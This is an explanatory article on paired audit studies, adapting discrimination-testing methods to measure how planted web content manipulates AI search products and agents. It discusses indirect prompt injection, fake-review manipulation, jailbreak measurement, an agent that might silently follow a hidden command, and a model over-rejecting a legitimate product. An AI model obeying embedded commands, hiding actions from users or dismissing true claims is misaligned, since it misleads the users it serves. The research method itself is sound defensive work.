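# Paired audit studies of AI search and AI agents: measuring how easily outsiders can manipulate deployed systems

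## What a paired audit is and why AI systems call for one

An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers make controlled approaches to a real decision maker, such as an employer or a landlord, and record the response. In a paired audit, they make two approaches that match in every relevant respect except one and compare the outcomes. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination, but it can also measure how easily outsiders manipulate AI search and AI agents. AI search products retrieve web pages and have a language model write one answer from them. In an AI agent, a language model takes a series of steps for a user, such as searching, clicking or buying. When researchers audit these systems, they vary web content from a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the provider. They measure manipulability, which is the change in the rate of a specified outcome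 that a specified kind of third-party content causes under stated conditions.

### Paired tests of landlords and employers

The first sizeable published audit took place in England in the late 1960s. According to Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, the researchers doubted that interviews would reveal the extent of racial discrimination, so they sent white English, white immigrant and black applicants to seek the same housing, jobs and services. The US housing department ran its first national study in 1977 and has run another about once a decade since.

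*Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross) describes a rental test in which two testers, one white and one from a minority, ask about the same apartment under a common protocol. The testers resemble each other in age and appearance and are assigned the same income and family status. Each writes up the visit separately, and someone else later compares the two accounts. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reviews four national studies. In the most recent, testers carried out more than 8,000 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black renters learned of 11.4% fewer available units than equally qualified white renters and saw 4.2% fewer.

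Two testers can also get different answers for reasons unrelated to race. For example, the agent may have let the apartment between their visits. Ross therefore separates a gross measure, the share of tests in which the white tester fared better, from a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester fared better. In the 1989 national study, the gross figure for whether the advertised rental was available was 17.2% in tests pairing African American and white testers, and the net figure was 5.5%. The net measure is also imperfect, because it treats every result that favours the minority tester as chance. A "sandwich test" addresses this by adding a second white tester. Race cannot explain a difference between the two white testers, so the frequency of such differences indicates how much chance contributes.

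Critics dispute how closely any two human testers can match, and testers usually know what the study is for. A correspondence study, an audit done in writing, replaces testers with fictitious applications. The classic example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. For most ads they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and within each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a Chicago street survey did not readily link to the intended race.

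Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight additional years of experience. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of ads, mostly by calling nobody. They favoured White applicants in 111 ads and African-American applicants in 46, so nearly 5,000 résumés yielded only 157 ads that showed any difference between the names. In a test with two approaches, the equivalent of such an ad is a discordant pair, one whose halves have different outcomes.

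Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. They measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, the names they used only suggested race, and newspaper ads are only one of several ways to find work.

### Why the pair supports a causal claim

Researchers can learn almost nothing about an employer's motives from a single application that gets no reply. The vacancy may have closed, the résumé may have been weak, or the employer may have called nobody. Records of real applicants don't solve the problem, because employers see things about candidates that researchers do not. Researchers can avoid these difficulties by sending out the same résumé under randomly assigned names, sometimes White and sometimes African-American, so that apart from the names the two groups of applications differ only by chance.

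Pairing means that each employer receives both names, so differences between employers, cities and seasons affect both groups equally. Callback rates in the résumé study dropped after September 11, 2001, but the racial gap stayed the same. Gaddis notes that some researchers send each employer only one application to avoid raising suspicion. This loses some statistical power. Ross explains that a firm will usually treat two closely similar approaches the same way, which makes a systematic difference easier to distinguish from noise.

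Much the same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand of mattress, and the maker has filled the web with flattering pages. The recommendation alone does not show that those pages had any effect. The model may have learned to favor the brand in training, or independent reviewers may like the mattress. In a paired audit, auditors ask the system the same question twice, once with the flattering pages available to it (the treated arm) and once without them (the control arm), and repeat this over many questions.

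### How AI search and agents use the web

An AI search system takes several steps between the user's question and its answer, and third-party content can matter at each. A language model first rewrites the question into one or more search queries. Google's guidance to website owners on generative AI in Search gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which the system might turn into parallel searches about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these hidden steps in ChatGPT between March and July 2026. They asked two of its model settings, 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant, 80 questions 20 times each. ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words in the runs where they could see its queries. When the question was in Chinese, it searched only in English in about two-thirds of runs.

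A search engine then retrieves pages for each query and ranks them. Google uses its ordinary index and ranking systems, so a page missing from the index cannot appear in the answer. Next, the system selects its sources and discards most of the pages it found. ChatGPT's 5.5 Instant setting retrieved about 23 main candidate pages per run and cited six or seven, counting pages attached to a citation as support. The 5.4 Thinking setting, which often searches in several rounds, issued nearly 12 queries per run, retrieved about 74 main candidates and cited about eight pages.

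Last, the model writes the answer. In the general scheme that *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes, it works from summaries of the retrieved pages. Most of the competition between pages may happen before this step, since *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that most of the variation in citations arises in retrieval. A test that gives the model a fixed set of pages leaves out retrieval.

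An AI agent may act on what it reads, for example by making a purchase, whereas a search product leaves the user with a recommendation to weigh up. Google describes browser agents that book a reservation or compare products by analysing screenshots of a page, its underlying code structure and its accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a description of the page that browsers build for tools such as screen readers. What the agent finds on one page can determine which page it opens next.

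### Where a third party can enter

A third party can influence the answer without access to the model. Anyone can publish a page, post in a forum or leave a review, and the text reaches the model if the system retrieves it. A page may match the rewritten queries better than its rivals, rank higher or be selected as a source, and its wording may then shape the answer.

Much of this activity is ordinary marketing. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI search will cite or recommend its subject, and it ranges from writing clear product descriptions to fabricating claims. Google acknowledges that its AI features can show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forum discussions. It tells site owners that seeking inauthentic "mentions" is less helpful than it might seem, and that its spam policy prohibits creating separate pages for every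 variation of a search mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Google gives no figures for how well its systems resist such content, but a paired audit could provide some.

An auditor has to distinguish two kinds of third-party manipulation. Manipulation by evidence uses false or promotional claims about the subject of the question, such as an invented award or a sham product comparison. The model treats these claims as information, like the content of any other page. Manipulation by instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, uses text containing instructions to the model about what to say or do.

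False claims and embedded commands exploit different weaknesses. A search product should change its answer when the evidence changes, so its fault with false claims is giving poor evidence too much weight, and people can reasonably disagree about how much is too much. Obeying a command in a stranger's web page is plainly a failure, because the page has no authority to give the system orders. The two also need different defences, since a filter that caught every embedded command would still miss a fake review that contained none. An audit that mixed both in its treated arm could find an effect without showing which weakness had produced it.

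### Auditing algorithms from outside

Researchers were testing software in similar ways well before language models became common. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting the audit study to internet platforms. They began with SABRE, the reservation system in which American Airlines listed many carriers' flights but favoured its own. US regulators responded in 1984 by requiring disclosure of the sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose behaviour depends on the data as well as the code. They noted that even expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking algorithm did.

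Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing platforms: inspecting the code, collecting reports from ordinary users, sending automated queries, running fictitious accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting people to act as testers. Fictitious accounts and recruited testers come closest to the classic audit, because the researcher controls who appears to be asking. Sandvig and colleagues also saw that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, while an audit of a platform reaches a conclusion about one named company. That makes a platform audit more like investigative reporting and more likely to meet organised opposition.

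*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this work, defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system from outside and drawing conclusions from its aggregate output. The survey's leading example is Latanya Sweeney's study of the ads that Google showed beside searches for more than 2,000 real people's names. The ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was typical of Black people. Sweeney could not establish why. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's software might have learned which wording drew more clicks. She could not separate the effects of the advertisers' content from those of Google's choices because she could vary only the name in the search, whereas an audit of manipulation varies the content that outsiders supply.

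Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, were among the first to run a correspondence test on language models. They started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and asked a model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. Differences between the ratings of real men and women, or of real Black and White applicants, could reflect either bias or qualifications, so they made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They checked that the models inferred the intended race and gender from these cues, and in most cases agreement exceeded 90%. Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received higher ratings than White ones. In the published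 version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that training meant to correct bias may be the cause, though they had no direct evidence.

Gaebler and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result and recommend a separate audit for each use of a language model, because other studies had found disparities in the opposite direction. Passing such an audit also offers limited assurance. A system that deleted names before rating applicants would pass, even though the models could accurately infer race and gender from what remained. Manipulation audits have the same limitation, since a system that resists one kind of planted content may still yield to another. The study also did not test a product in use. As far as the researchers knew, the school district did not use any algorithm to rate applicants, and they wrote the instructions to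 the models themselves. A commercial search product adds its own retrieval and filters, which the auditor can neither see nor hold constant.

### What changes when the audited party is software

An auditor can ask a search product the same question fifty times and estimate a rate for that question in each arm. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé fifty times, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to pool results across employers who each saw a handful of applications. The auditor can also run the control arm twice and compare the results, which is the software counterpart of the sandwich test and takes little extra work.

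The repetition is necessary as well as convenient, because the same question does not bring back the same pages each time. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 41% of the candidate pages for 5.3 Instant and 45% of those for 5.5 Instant appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Suppose a system recommends a product in 30% of runs, and a planted page has no effect on it. If the runs are independent, the system will recommend the product in the treated run but not the control run in 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). The reverse will happen in another 21%, so the net effect is zero. An auditor who counted only the apparent successes would report that the page had worked in 21% of pairs.

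The provider can also change the product overnight. Metaxa and colleagues note that platforms change their algorithms constantly, often without announcement. Jiang and colleagues set out to study four ChatGPT settings, but two were withdrawn before the study was finished, leaving about 30 questions for each of those two instead of 80. Employers change too, but not all on the same day, whereas one update can shift every answer a product gives. An auditor therefore has to run the two halves of a pair close together in time. If all the control questions ran in one week and all the treated ones in the next, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the planted pages.

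## Deciding what counts as being manipulated

An auditor has to turn the word "manipulable" into a quantity before collecting any data. In a paired audit, that quantity is the difference between two rates:

effect = treated outcome rate − control outcome rate

Each rate is the share of runs in that arm that produce a specified outcome. If a search product recommends a certain mattress in 25% of treated runs and 10% of control runs, the effect is 15 percentage points. This figure applies to the task, type of content, product and date tested. It might well be different for questions about insurance, for fake forum posts instead of fake reviews, or for next month's version of the product.

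The definition should also specify how queries are phrased. Google shows an AI Overview, a written answer above the ordinary results, for only some searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found one on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. Those two groups also differed in subject, but *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared questions with the same questions cut down to keywords, and the rate still fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. An auditor who typed only full questions would overstate how often people who search by keyword see a manipulated answer.

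### Why the success rate alone misleads

Security researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of treated cases in which the system gives the outcome the manipulator wanted. This figure needs no control arm, and it can be badly wrong as a measure of influence. Suppose an auditor tests two assistants with the same planted pages:

| | Treated runs recommending the brand | Control runs recommending the brand | Attack success rate | Effect |
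|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 40% | 2 points |
| Assistant B | 25 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 25% | 22 points |

The planted pages changed B's recommendations far more than A's, although A's higher attack success rate makes it look more vulnerable. A would have recommended the brand almost as often without those pages.

Control rates can be high in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with harmful requests. In one well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts, the tested models complied with 31% to 52% without any attack. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that compliance with only one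 would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

The result also depends on how successes are counted. Some researchers try an attack many times and count it as successful if it works once. If each try has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified prompt from an older Llama model, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got at least one "success" on 83% of prompts. Similarly, an assistant that recommends a brand in 5% of control runs has about a 40% chance of recommending it at least once in ten runs, even without manipulation. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate per run, provided they count the same way in both arms.

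An auditor can get a control rate of zero by inventing the brand. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* and found no recommendations of their invented targets in 572 control runs, so for that outcome the attack success rate equalled the effect. However, an invented brand has no reputation, and a real one may be easier or harder to promote. Auditors who use real brands should report the control rate and the attack success rate as well as the difference, because a brand that already appears in 90% of answers can gain at most 10 percentage points.

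### When a page ought to change the answer

A search product should change its answer when the evidence changes. If an auditor compares the product's answers with and without a manipulative page, the difference therefore includes both this proper response to evidence and any undue response to manipulation.

To separate the effect of false claims from the effect of publishing any page at all, the control arm may need an honest page on the same subject, as similar as possible in length and type of site, that makes only true claims. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in 10% of runs with no added page, 25% with an accurate description of the product, and 40% with the same description plus an invented award. The manipulator has gained 30 percentage points, of which 15 come from the false award and 15 are what any honest seller might have gained. A regulator asking how much a manipulator can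 achieve would want the 30-point total, while an engineer measuring how much weight the system gives to false claims would want the 15 points from the award.

Comparing a false page only with an honest one can also hide a failure. If both pages raised the rate from 10% to 40%, the difference between them would be zero, even though the false claims had raised it by 30 points. Including a no-page arm as well is therefore safer. For manipulation by instruction, the natural control is the same page without the embedded command.

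An audit also needs an honest page to detect the opposite fault, over-rejection, in which the system dismisses a true claim or a legitimate product. A system that never recommended anything would appear perfectly resistant to manipulation but be useless. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not endorse a planted target in any of 264 manipulated cases. But when the researchers asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten scenarios that contained no manipulation. GPT-5.4-mini made no such error, but it recommended an invented add-on in all ten scenarios after the researchers planted pages about it.

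Auditors should record over-rejection in the treated arm too. A cluster of crude fake reviews might make a system more likely to reject every seller in the category, including honest ones. The rise in wrongful rejections is a second effect, which auditors can calculate the same way as the first.

### From retrieval to action

"The page influenced the system" can mean at least five things. The system may have retrieved the page, cited it, reused its content, endorsed its claim or taken an action because of it. Each is a separate outcome with its own treated and control rates, and a page can achieve one without achieving the next.

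ChatGPT cites only a minority of the pages it retrieves, as the counts by Jiang and colleagues showed. Retrieval and citation can also depend on different things. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that links from other sites affected which pages the systems retrieved, mostly for Google's Gemini, but had no detectable effect on which of its retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. A manipulator who bought links might therefore get a page retrieved more often without making it more likely to be cited once retrieved.

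Citation is a weak guide to what an answer contains. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) scored how much each cited page contributed to the answer. Pages that supplied a definition averaged 0.153, while pages that served only as a reference averaged 0.053. The share of citations that draw deeply on the cited page also varies by product. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that it was 22.3% for the Chinese assistant Doubao and 7.8% for its rival Yuanbao. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published their own test articles for *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* and found that 17.5% of answers cited one, but only 7.5% repeated a planted marker.

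The stages do not always come in order, either. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports data from Tannenbaum's company, Aiso, which measures how visible brands are in AI answers. He put 16 questions to a ChatGPT model ten times each. Four never produced a citation, but answers still named established brands. The model may have known the brands from training or used pages it did not credit. Either way, an auditor who checked only the citations would miss this kind of influence.

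An answer may repeat a claim in order to warn against it, so reuse does not amount to endorsement. An agent might recommend a product but not buy it because the price is above the user's limit, so endorsement need not lead to action. An agent could also follow a hidden command to open a link and never mention it in its report to the user. The auditor should choose the main outcome before the test, according to the harm in question. For a search product this will usually be endorsement, with the earlier stages recorded to show which stage a page failed to reach.

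### Publishing a page and having it retrieved

A manipulator controls whether a page exists but not whether the system retrieves it. Some runs involve no search. In March and April 2025, users of LMArena, a website for comparing models, collected nearly 14,000 answers from search-enabled models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. According to the models' own logs, 15.6% of those answers involved no web search, including 34% of answers from the Gemini models and 24% from the GPT-4o models. The logs may be incomplete, because *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-4o Search as always searching before it answers. These models are also old, so the figures don't show how often current products skip the search.

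More recent evidence suggests that how often these products search the web depends heavily on the task. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten products questions chosen to call for web evidence, and the share of answers with citations ranged from 80.8% for Google's AI search to 100% for Grok and Perplexity. Tannenbaum examined 80 requests that real users had made to ChatGPT, from a dataset assembled in February 2026. He found search queries for 18 of the 23 commercial requests but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and his company chose it, though a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. A planted page about mattresses therefore has many more chances to be retrieved than one about history.

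Publishing a page therefore has an average effect across all runs and a usually larger effect in the runs that retrieve it. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients do not take the treatment they are offered. Comparing everyone offered the treatment with everyone in the control group measures the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of the offer. The complier average causal effect is the treatment's average effect on patients who take it when offered. *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* (Edwards, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate the second effect from the first when the control group has no access to the treatment.

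A hypothetical audit using their method has 1,000 runs in each arm. The auditor publishes a page, and 300 of the treated runs retrieve it.

| | Treated: runs | Treated: recommend the brand | Control: runs | Control: recommend the brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would retrieve the page if it existed | 300 | 150 (50%) | 300 (inferred) | 90 (30%, inferred) |
| Would not retrieve it | 700 | 70 (10%) | 700 (inferred) | 70 (10%, inferred) |
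| All runs | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The publication effect is 22 − 16 = 6 points. Nobody can see which control runs would have retrieved the page, but because runs were assigned at random, there should be about 300 of them. The other 700 should behave like the 700 treated runs that did not retrieve it, accounting for about 70 of the 160 control recommendations. That leaves 90 recommendations among the 300, or 30%, so the implied effect of publication when the page is retrieved is 50 − 30 = 20 points. Dividing the publication effect by the retrieval rate gives the same answer, 6 / 0.30 = 20.

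Comparing only the treated runs that retrieved the page with the whole control arm would greatly overstate the effect here, giving 50 − 16 = 34 points. Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, explains that whether someone takes a treatment is settled after assignment, so selecting on it undoes the randomisation. Patients who finish a course of therapy, for example, may be more motivated than those who drop out. Runs also differ from one another. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT adds a brand the user did not name to 28% of its search queries, and that its queries in two runs of the same question on the same day overlap by only 2.7%. A run that searches for the target brand by name is more likely to retrieve the planted page, and it was probably more likely to recommend the brand even without the page.

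Tannenbaum found that, for the same question and the same product, GPT models mentioned a brand 40.2 points more often in runs that cited the brand's own website than in runs that did not, even after he excluded runs whose search queries named the brand. The website may have caused some of that gap, but the rest could come from other differences between the runs. Tannenbaum calls the analysis observational.

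The 20-point figure assumes that control runs have no access to the page, which takes careful design on the live web. It also assumes that publishing the page makes no difference to runs that do not retrieve it, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. This second assumption would fail if other sites copied the page and the system retrieved the copies. If copies raised the recommendation rate by 2 points in the 70% of runs that missed the original, they would contribute 1.4 of the 6 points, and the effect of retrieving the original would be 4.6 / 0.30, or about 15 points.

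The auditor must also observe retrieval correctly. If the logs showed only half of the retrievals, the true retrieval rate would be 60% and the effect 10 points. Citations can't replace logs, because if the system cited the page in 10% of runs, dividing 6 points by 0.10 would assume that the page had no influence whenever the system retrieved it without citing it. Hesser points out two further conditions that apply to any randomised trial. One run must not affect another, as it could if the product remembered earlier conversations. The treatment must also not have hidden versions, as it would if some runs retrieved the full page and others only a two-line summary.

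Even when all of this holds, the result applies only to some runs. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) showed that such a calculation gives the average effect for those whose participation the assignment changes. In the example, those are the runs that retrieve the page because it exists, and the effect might have been different in the other 700 if they had been given the page. The estimate is also less precise, because dividing by 0.30 turns a margin of error of 4 points on the publication effect into one of about 13 points.

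I would expect most readers of an audit to care about the publication effect, because it describes what a manipulator gets for the effort.

The effect when retrieved is more useful for comparing models because it leaves out differences in how often their search engines find the page.

### Scoring the answers

The auditor needs a way to decide whether each answer shows the outcome. Software can find a marker by matching text, although it will miss paraphrases. Deciding whether an answer endorses a brand takes judgement. An answer that lists the brand fifth among eight "options to consider" may or may not count as a recommendation, so the auditor needs a written rule for such cases before seeing the results. Two people can then score each answer independently, without knowing which arm it came from, and settle disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance.

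Human scoring becomes expensive over thousands of runs, so many researchers have a language model do it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it marks as true, and its specificity is the share of false cases that it marks as false, with human labels as the standard. If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

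judged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If the true recommendation rates are 30% in the treated arm and 10% in the control arm, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% will report 48% and 36%. The measured effect is then 12 points instead of 20. When the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. This error makes the system look more resistant to manipulation than it is, but it cannot create an effect where there is none.

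If a judge's accuracy differs between control and treated answers, it can create a false effect. Treated answers discuss the planted brand more often, sometimes to criticise it, and a careless judge may mistake criticism for a recommendation. Suppose 20% of answers in both arms actually recommend the brand, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 95% for control answers and 85% for treated ones. The measured rates will be 22% for control and 30% for treated answers, a difference of 8 points when the true difference is zero.

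*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, with two models in place of two arms. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of a language-model judge put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking the more accurate model's answers.

If the auditor knows the judge's accuracy, the formula can be turned round:

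true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, this correction takes 48% back to 30% and 36% back to 10%. The judge's accuracy has to be measured separately for each arm, using a sample of answers that people have also labelled. When Fiedler applied one set of accuracy figures to both models, the correction made the result worse and put the better model 33 points behind. Using separate figures removed the confident error, but the judge was so inaccurate that the corrected estimate was too uncertain to use.

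The choice of judge also matters. Chen and colleagues found that models rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers 0.31 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an outside model did, which is a good reason not to have a system judge its own answers. Checking a judge properly takes a fair amount of human labour. For a judge with the error rates in the example and a judged rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the confidence interval for a single rate to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled answers, however many answers the judge scores. A paired audit needs a similar sample for each arm.

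## Choosing and matching the pairs

After choosing the outcome, the auditor has to create two situations that differ only in the content under test. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this by changing the name on a résumé. With AI systems, an auditor can create four kinds of pair by changing the set of pages a model reads, the subject of the question, the date a page appears, or the version of a page that a web server sends to each visitor.

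| Pairing | What it holds fixed | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The same task with one source swapped | The question, the model and every other page the model reads | The new page differs in length or style as well as in the claim under test; the live system would never have retrieved it |
| Two invented twin entities, one promoted | The system, the date, the topic and the lack of any earlier reputation | One name has more appealing associations; the twins compete for a place in the same answer |
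| The same entity before and after publication, with an untouched twin | The entity's name and reputation, and any change over time that affects both twins equally | Some other event affects only one twin; the new page affects the untouched twin too |
| Two versions of one page, served at random to visiting agents | The address, the site, its search ranking and the period of the test | An agent loads both versions; a cache passes one visitor's copy to another |

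Pairs match most closely when they differ in only one source. For example, the auditor can store the search results for a question about mattresses, replace one page with a manipulated version in the same position, and have the model answer from each set. However, this doesn't test whether the search system would retrieve the manipulated page.

Because a page on the live web cannot be both present and absent at the same moment, the auditor can instead invent two brands with the same features, similar names and equally good websites, and promote only one. A coin toss should decide which brand is promoted. One name will always be slightly better than the other, perhaps because it resembles a real company's, but over many pairs the promoted brand will have the better name about half the time. Using trial runs to check that the brands are well matched is a poor substitute for the coin toss. If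 a system's true rate of recommending a brand is 10%, there is a 12% chance that it will not recommend that brand in any of 20 trial runs (0.9²⁰), so well-matched brands can look different and badly matched ones can look alike.

A before-and-after comparison suits an entity that already has a reputation. Suppose a system recommends a brand in 10% of runs before a new page is published and 28% afterwards, while the rate for its twin, which gets no new page, rises from 10% to 16%. The estimated effect is (28 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 12 percentage points. This assumes that both brands would have gained 6 points without the new page. The auditor can check whether their rates moved together in the weeks before publication, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

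For agents that browse, the auditor's server can randomly assign each visitor one of the two versions. The visitor has to keep the same version for the whole visit, because an agent that reloads the page and gets the other version has been exposed to both conditions. This method works only for agents that fetch the page directly. A search engine usually keeps a single stored copy, so answers based on that copy do not depend on the random assignment.

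In every design, the two pages may differ in what they imply as well as in what they state. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* describes a common way to handle this in studies of politicians. State legislators might guess a constituent's party from the constituent's race, so Butler and Broockman, in a 2011 study, held the letter writer's party preference constant. Similarly, a page that claims an invented award will tend to be longer than a plain description and to mention an outside organisation, so the honest control page can include an equally long passage about a real organisation.

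### Equal averages with unequal spread

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that researchers could match applicants perfectly on average and still find discrimination where there was none, or miss it where it existed. Employers care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show. Suppose they believe that two groups have the same average level of these qualities but that one group varies more. They call back anyone whose overall quality, seen and unseen, exceeds a threshold that is the same for everyone.

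If the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution, the chance of a callback is

P(callback) = 1 − Φ(bar / standard deviation)

The bar here is the level of unseen quality that an applicant needs, given the résumé, measured from the average. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, illustrated the problem with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, which give these results:

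| | Group with standard deviation 1 | Group with standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak résumés: bar one unit above the average | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Strong résumés: bar one unit below the average | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The more varied group has more people whose unseen qualities are unusually good or unusually bad. This helps the group when résumés are weak, because applicants then need unusually good unseen qualities, and hurts it when résumés are strong, because applicants then only need to avoid being unusually bad. The researchers would find a gap of about nine points in either case, but which group it favored would depend on how strong they had made the résumés.

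Heckman noted that audit studies rarely reported this level, and argued that the level might account for the racial gaps in three major audits of hiring. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1% of 241 audits, and only the black tester did in 5.8%. In Denver, the figures were 4.8% and 8.3% of 145 audits. He showed that differences in spread could produce such patterns, but he did not measure the spreads, so he did not establish that they had.

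Gaebler and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of real job applicants, before changing any names, and found that which group passed more often could depend on the cutoff. When they counted only the top rating of 5 as a pass, the model passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When they also counted 4, it passed White applicants more often, and when they added 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, but two audits that each reported a single, different cutoff could have reached opposite conclusions.

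### Neumark's correction

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to separate discrimination from a difference in spread. The method requires résumés of varying quality. In his model, the chance of a callback is

P(callback) = Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ]

X is the quality of the résumé, β is how much employers value it, c is the bar for a callback, and σ is the spread of unseen qualities. The penalty for belonging to the minority group is γ, which is negative if employers discriminate and zero for the majority. If all the résumés are equally good, a low callback rate could come from γ or σ. But a larger σ also makes a better résumé count for less, because more callbacks then depend on unseen qualities. Researchers can therefore estimate σ from how strongly each group's callbacks respond to better résumés.

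In the example above, suppose the researchers also send résumés that are one unit stronger than the weak ones. The bar is then at the average for both groups, so each group's callback rate is 50%. In standard deviations, the first group has moved from −1 to 0 and the second from −0.67 to 0. The second group moved two-thirds as far, so its spread must be 1.5 times as large. Multiplying −0.67 by 1.5 gives −1, the same starting point as the first group. The penalty is therefore zero, and the difference in callbacks came entirely from the difference in spread. If the result had been −1.3, the remaining −0.3 would have been the penalty.

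The method assumes that employers hire applicants who clear a threshold, that unseen qualities are normally distributed, and that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups. The last assumption could easily fail, for instance if employers discounted degrees held by black applicants. A study that varies several qualifications can partly test it, because a difference between the groups in the spread of unseen qualities would weaken the effects of all the qualifications in the same proportion. In one set of simulations where Neumark deliberately broke the assumption, the method still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some, it got the direction right but the size wrong.

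Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent both weaker and stronger résumés, so their data suited Neumark's method. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names. In Neumark's main estimates, the spread of unseen qualities was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for African-American names as for White names. After he removed the influence of this uneven spread, the penalty for African-American names was 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of about 3. The uneven spread had apparently hidden some of the discrimination. However, each estimate of the penalty had a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant. The reanalysis does not support the idea that spread explained away the original finding, but its estimates are too imprecise to show exactly how much larger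 the true penalty was.

### Rival sources and the size of the effect

An auditor who assigns content at random avoids most of this difficulty. When the auditor swaps one page in a set of search results, both arms concern the same brand, so the model has learned the same things about it in training. Any systematic difference between the arms is an effect of the page. A page that raises the recommendation rate changes what users see, whether it does so by making the model rate the brand more highly or by making its answers more erratic.

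The amount of evidence a brand needs to be recommended still matters, because a search product usually compares brands with one another. Suppose the product recommends a brand when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for its best rival, and this difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. A planted page adds half a unit of evidence for the brand.

| Strength of the rival, relative to the brand | Control | Treated | Effect |
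|---|---|---|---|
| Two units stronger | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Equal | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
| Two units weaker | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 points |

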